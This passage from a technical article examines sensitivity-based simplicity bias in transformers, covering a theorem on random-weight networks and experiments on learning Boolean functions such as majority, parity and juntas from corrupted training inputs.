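inputs with sensitivity 0. Here D is the width of the network and L is the number of layers. With four layers of width 128, the bound is about n^10.9. That is a vanishing share of all 2^n inputs, but the first-bit function has no such inputs, and neither does any parity, however few bits it depends on. Random weights therefore almost surely fail to compute these functions on long inputs.

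The proof has four steps:

1. Hahn and Rofin had already limited how far one flip can move the final score. The limit is of order 1/n, multiplied by how much layer normalisation magnifies differences on the original input and on the flipped one.
2. The magnification is large only if the D coordinates of some vector are almost equal. A random bias shifts each coordinate independently, so the probability that their standard deviation falls below a small η is at most of order η^(D-1).
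3. For any one long input, it is therefore very likely that no single flip moves the score by 2ξ, the distance between the two answers. The sensitivity at that input is then 0.
4. The probability of failure falls so fast with n that its sum over all lengths is finite, even for many inputs at once. By a standard result, the Borel-Cantelli lemma, failures then almost surely occur at only finitely many lengths.

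The result reflects a real bias, because most Boolean functions have few insensitive inputs. In a uniformly random function, each input has sensitivity 0 with probability 2^(-n), so the expected number of such inputs across all 2^n inputs is one. About 37% of functions have none.

Layer normalisation usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the theorem sets this constant to zero. Any positive constant limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues show that the transformer then cannot compute any non-constant function, including majority, with a fixed margin on sufficiently long inputs.

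### The first bit and majority

Majority has exponentially many inputs with sensitivity 0, so the main theorem does not rule it out. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that random weights compute majority with positive probability. As evidence, they trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every transformer trained on majority learned it perfectly, and those trained on parity failed.

But every transformer trained on the first bit also learned it perfectly, with a sensitivity close to 1 across the test strings. The theorem doesn't specify the input length at which such functions become unreachable, and it may be enormous. If the constant in layer normalisation is 10^(-5) and the network has two layers, the two magnification factors in step 1 can multiply to about 10^10, so the 1/n limit may have no practical effect until n is of that order.

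The conjecture also appears to conflict with the proof. Step 3 applies to any input, including, for each odd length n, one with (n+1)/2 bits equal to +1 and the rest equal to -1. If the width is more than about four times the number of layers, the probability that a random transformer has sensitivity 0 at this input tends to 1, but majority has sensitivity (n+1)/2 there. The probability that random weights compute majority at every length with a fixed margin is therefore zero, as it is for the first bit. The theorem does not give this result because it uses only the number of insensitive inputs, not which inputs they are.

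Step 3 also seems to give a stronger result about the profile than Kövér and colleagues prove. They show only that the number of insensitive inputs grows at least like a power of n, and they leave exponential growth open. The bound in step 3 is the same for every input, so averaging it over all inputs shows that, for wide enough networks, the expected share of inputs with any pivotal bit tends to zero. This fits their experiments with random transformers, in which the vast majority of 100-bit strings had sensitivity at or near 0.

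If long inputs do make majority easier to learn than the first bit, it is probably because an insensitive network makes fewer errors on majority. A network that cannot respond to single flips gets majority wrong only near a tie, and near-ties make up 16% of inputs at 101 bits and 1.6% at 10,001 bits. On the first-bit function, a network that never responds to the first bit is wrong half the time at every length. Average sensitivity ranks the first bit as simpler because, although near-ties are few, each contains many bits that would change the output if flipped. Noise stability also ranks the first bit as simpler.

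A function's probability under random weights is only indirectly linked to its probability after training. If training only discarded the random weights that disagree with the data, a function with probability zero before training would still have probability zero afterwards, but gradient descent adjusts the weights instead. The first-bit function can also have a positive probability under random weights at any fixed input length.

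### Training on corrupted inputs

Low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong function when its training inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues drew a random input X, computed its label f(X), and then flipped each bit of X with probability p to get a corrupted input Z. They trained the network only on pairs of Z and f(X), then tested it on clean inputs.

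The best possible predictor for the corrupted data follows from the noise operator. All clean inputs are equally likely and flips are symmetric, so after seeing Z = z, the original X is distributed like z with each bit flipped with probability p. With labels ±1, the average label given z is therefore T_ρ f(z), where ρ = 1-2p. The best guess is the more likely label, so the best predictor is

f*(z) = sign(T_ρ f(z))

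On corrupted inputs, the target f is right with probability ½ + ½ Stab_ρ[f]. The best predictor f* is right with probability ½ + ½ E|T_ρ f|, which is at least as high. A network that minimises its error on corrupted data therefore learns f* instead of f whenever the two differ enough.

For some functions f, the sign of T_ρ f is f itself. The noise operator multiplies a parity of k bits by ρ^k, which leaves its sign unchanged. For the majority of an odd number of bits, T_ρ f(z) is positive exactly when most of the bits in z are +1. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, call functions with this property self-predicting. A self-predicting function doesn't need high stability. The parity of all n bits is the least stable function, but its value on the noisy input z is still the best prediction of its value on the original input.

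Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with varied settings, on 2,000 corrupted examples of a majority function. The function was the majority of 5 bits out of 20 or 40, or of 3 bits out of 50. At modest noise levels, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM and came close to the theoretical optimum. With 5,000 examples of the parity of 4 bits out of 20, many runs of both designs failed. Transformers succeeded more often, and LSTMs almost never learned the parity from corrupted inputs.

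Parity gets harder quickly because each relevant bit is another chance for an error. At p = 0.1, an odd number of the four relevant bits flip with probability ½(1 - 0.8⁴), or about 30%. This is equivalent to training the network with about 30% of its labels wrong.

### Why the best predictor is usually less sensitive

Noise shrinks the high-degree terms of f most, so the sign of T_ρ f tends to be less sensitive than f. For a uniformly random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues calculated by how much:

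I[f*] ≈ (n/π) · arccos(2p(1-p) / (p² + (1-p)²))

The formula adds up, over the n bits, the probability that flipping a bit changes the sign of T_ρ f. For one bit, let A be the average of f over noise on the other bits when noise leaves that bit unchanged, and B the average when noise flips it. Then T_ρ f equals (1-p)A + pB at the original input and pA + (1-p)B after the bit is flipped in the input. For a random function of many bits, A and B behave like independent Gaussians with equal variance, so the correlation between the two sums is the fraction inside the arccosine. By the angle argument used for majority, their signs differ with probability arccos(that fraction)/π.

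A random function has an average sensitivity of about 0.5n. The formula gives the function's best predictor an average sensitivity of 0.43n at p = 0.1, 0.34n at p = 0.2 and 0.24n at p = 0.3.

With light noise, the formula holds only when n is very large. At p = 0.1 and n = 10, the uncorrupted input alone contributes 88% of the variance of T_ρ f, so the best predictor nearly always agrees with f. That share doesn't fall below 10% until n is about 190. This fits Peters and colleagues' observation that for random functions of 5 to 7 bits, f* was usually identical to f at noise rates below about 10%.

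Peters and colleagues found a weighted majority of six bits that violates the inequality I[f*] ≤ I[f] at p = 0.4, although the inequality held for every function of up to four bits and for several million random functions of five to eight bits.

### Random juntas and a constructed trap

Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random juntas, each depending on 5 to 7 of 10 input bits, at noise rates of up to 30%. f* was never more sensitive than the target f. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted data and overfitted little, but they recovered the target only when f and f* were nearly equal in sensitivity and in error on corrupted data.

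This experiment does not show that simplicity bias caused the failures. Peters and colleagues acknowledge as a confounder that the gap in error grew along with the gap in sensitivity. Any learner that predicts the corrupted data well enough would choose f*, whether or not it prefers simple functions.

In principle, we can still recover the clean target f by dividing each degree-k coefficient of T_ρ f by ρ^k. But at p = 0.3, the noise shrinks a degree-7 coefficient to 0.16% of its size, so estimating it takes a great many examples. Ordinary training also rewards predicting the corrupted data rather than undoing the noise.

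To separate simplicity from accuracy, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that predicts corrupted data almost as well as f* but is more sensitive. They chose a function that returns +1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are +1, with p = 0.2. The table compares it with another of their targets, the majority of four bits (counting ties as +1), with p = 0.32. Both rows follow from the formula for f*.

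| | Three or four of eight | Majority of four |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor f* returns +1 when | two, three or four bits are +1 | at least one bit is +1 |
| Average sensitivity of the target | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Average sensitivity of f* | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the target on corrupted inputs | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy of f* on corrupted inputs | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Error of f* on clean inputs | 11% | 25% |

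For the eight-bit function, the corrupted data barely distinguish the target from f*. Across 10,000 training examples, f* predicts about 39 more labels correctly than the target does, which is only slightly above the chance variation of about 33. A learner's bias can therefore determine which function it learns. Transformers moved towards f*, the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but because they memorised the training data.

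Peters and colleagues then changed the preference for low sensitivity by subtracting λ · I[f̂] from the loss, where f̂ is the function the network currently computes and λ sets the strength of the term. This rewards sensitivity, although the abstract of *Trapped by simplicity* describes it as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions. With λ = 1, most transformers ended up much closer to the target, and some learned it. Since the data and the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that this preference had kept the transformers away from the target.

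The remedy works only for a narrow range of λ. Corrupted validation data cannot be used to find that range, because f* scores at least as well on them as the target does. When the target was the majority of four bits, the reward failed at many strengths. On corrupted data, that target is 2.2 percentage points less accurate than f*. It is also less accurate than always answering +1, which is right 68.75% of the time.

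Peters and colleagues note that their inputs were uniformly random, their tasks were small, and random juntas may not resemble practical problems. The effect also requires f* to differ from f, which takes noise rates that may be higher than those in natural data. They considered only independent flips, but correlated flips can favour higher-degree terms. If two bits always flip together, the noise can change each bit but not their product.

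### When a bias towards simple functions helps

Low sensitivity helps when the training data are clean and the test inputs are corrupted. Suppose a network computes a function f̂ that is wrong on a fraction ε of clean inputs and has average sensitivity I[f̂]. Flipping each input bit with probability p changes its output with probability at most p · I[f̂], so Peters and colleagues bound its error on corrupted inputs by ε + p · I[f̂]. With p = 0.05 and an average sensitivity of 1.5, corruption adds at most 7.5 percentage points to the error. However, a preference for low-sensitivity functions can make a network learn the wrong function when the training data are noisy.

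On any unseen input, half of the functions that fit a training set give one output and half give the other, so a bias that raises accuracy for some targets must lower it for others. A bias towards low average sensitivity or high noise stability therefore improves generalisation only when the target is simple by that measure, or at least simpler than the alternatives that fit the data.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on learning the parity of half of d input bits. The transformers lost less accuracy when some training labels were wrong, but more when d increased. With 8,000 correctly labeled examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the fully connected network learned the parity of 11 bits out of 22, while the transformer did not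 fit the training data for 9 out of 18.

The transformer did poorly partly because it learned slowly. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, transformers learned 10 bits out of 20 from 240,000 examples. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network, and only the transformer used dropout and weight decay, which can themselves reduce the memorising of wrong labels.

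Tuning an architecture for one task can make it worse at others. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's activation function and softmax with curves optimised for one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, these networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. Most of the gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the modified networks did worse than standard transformers. The gains on English text and computer code carried over between datasets but were small, which suggests that the standard transformer's biases already suit language fairly well. Teney and colleagues used small networks and did not measure average sensitivity or noise stability, so their results do not show whether either could predict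 which architecture suits which task.
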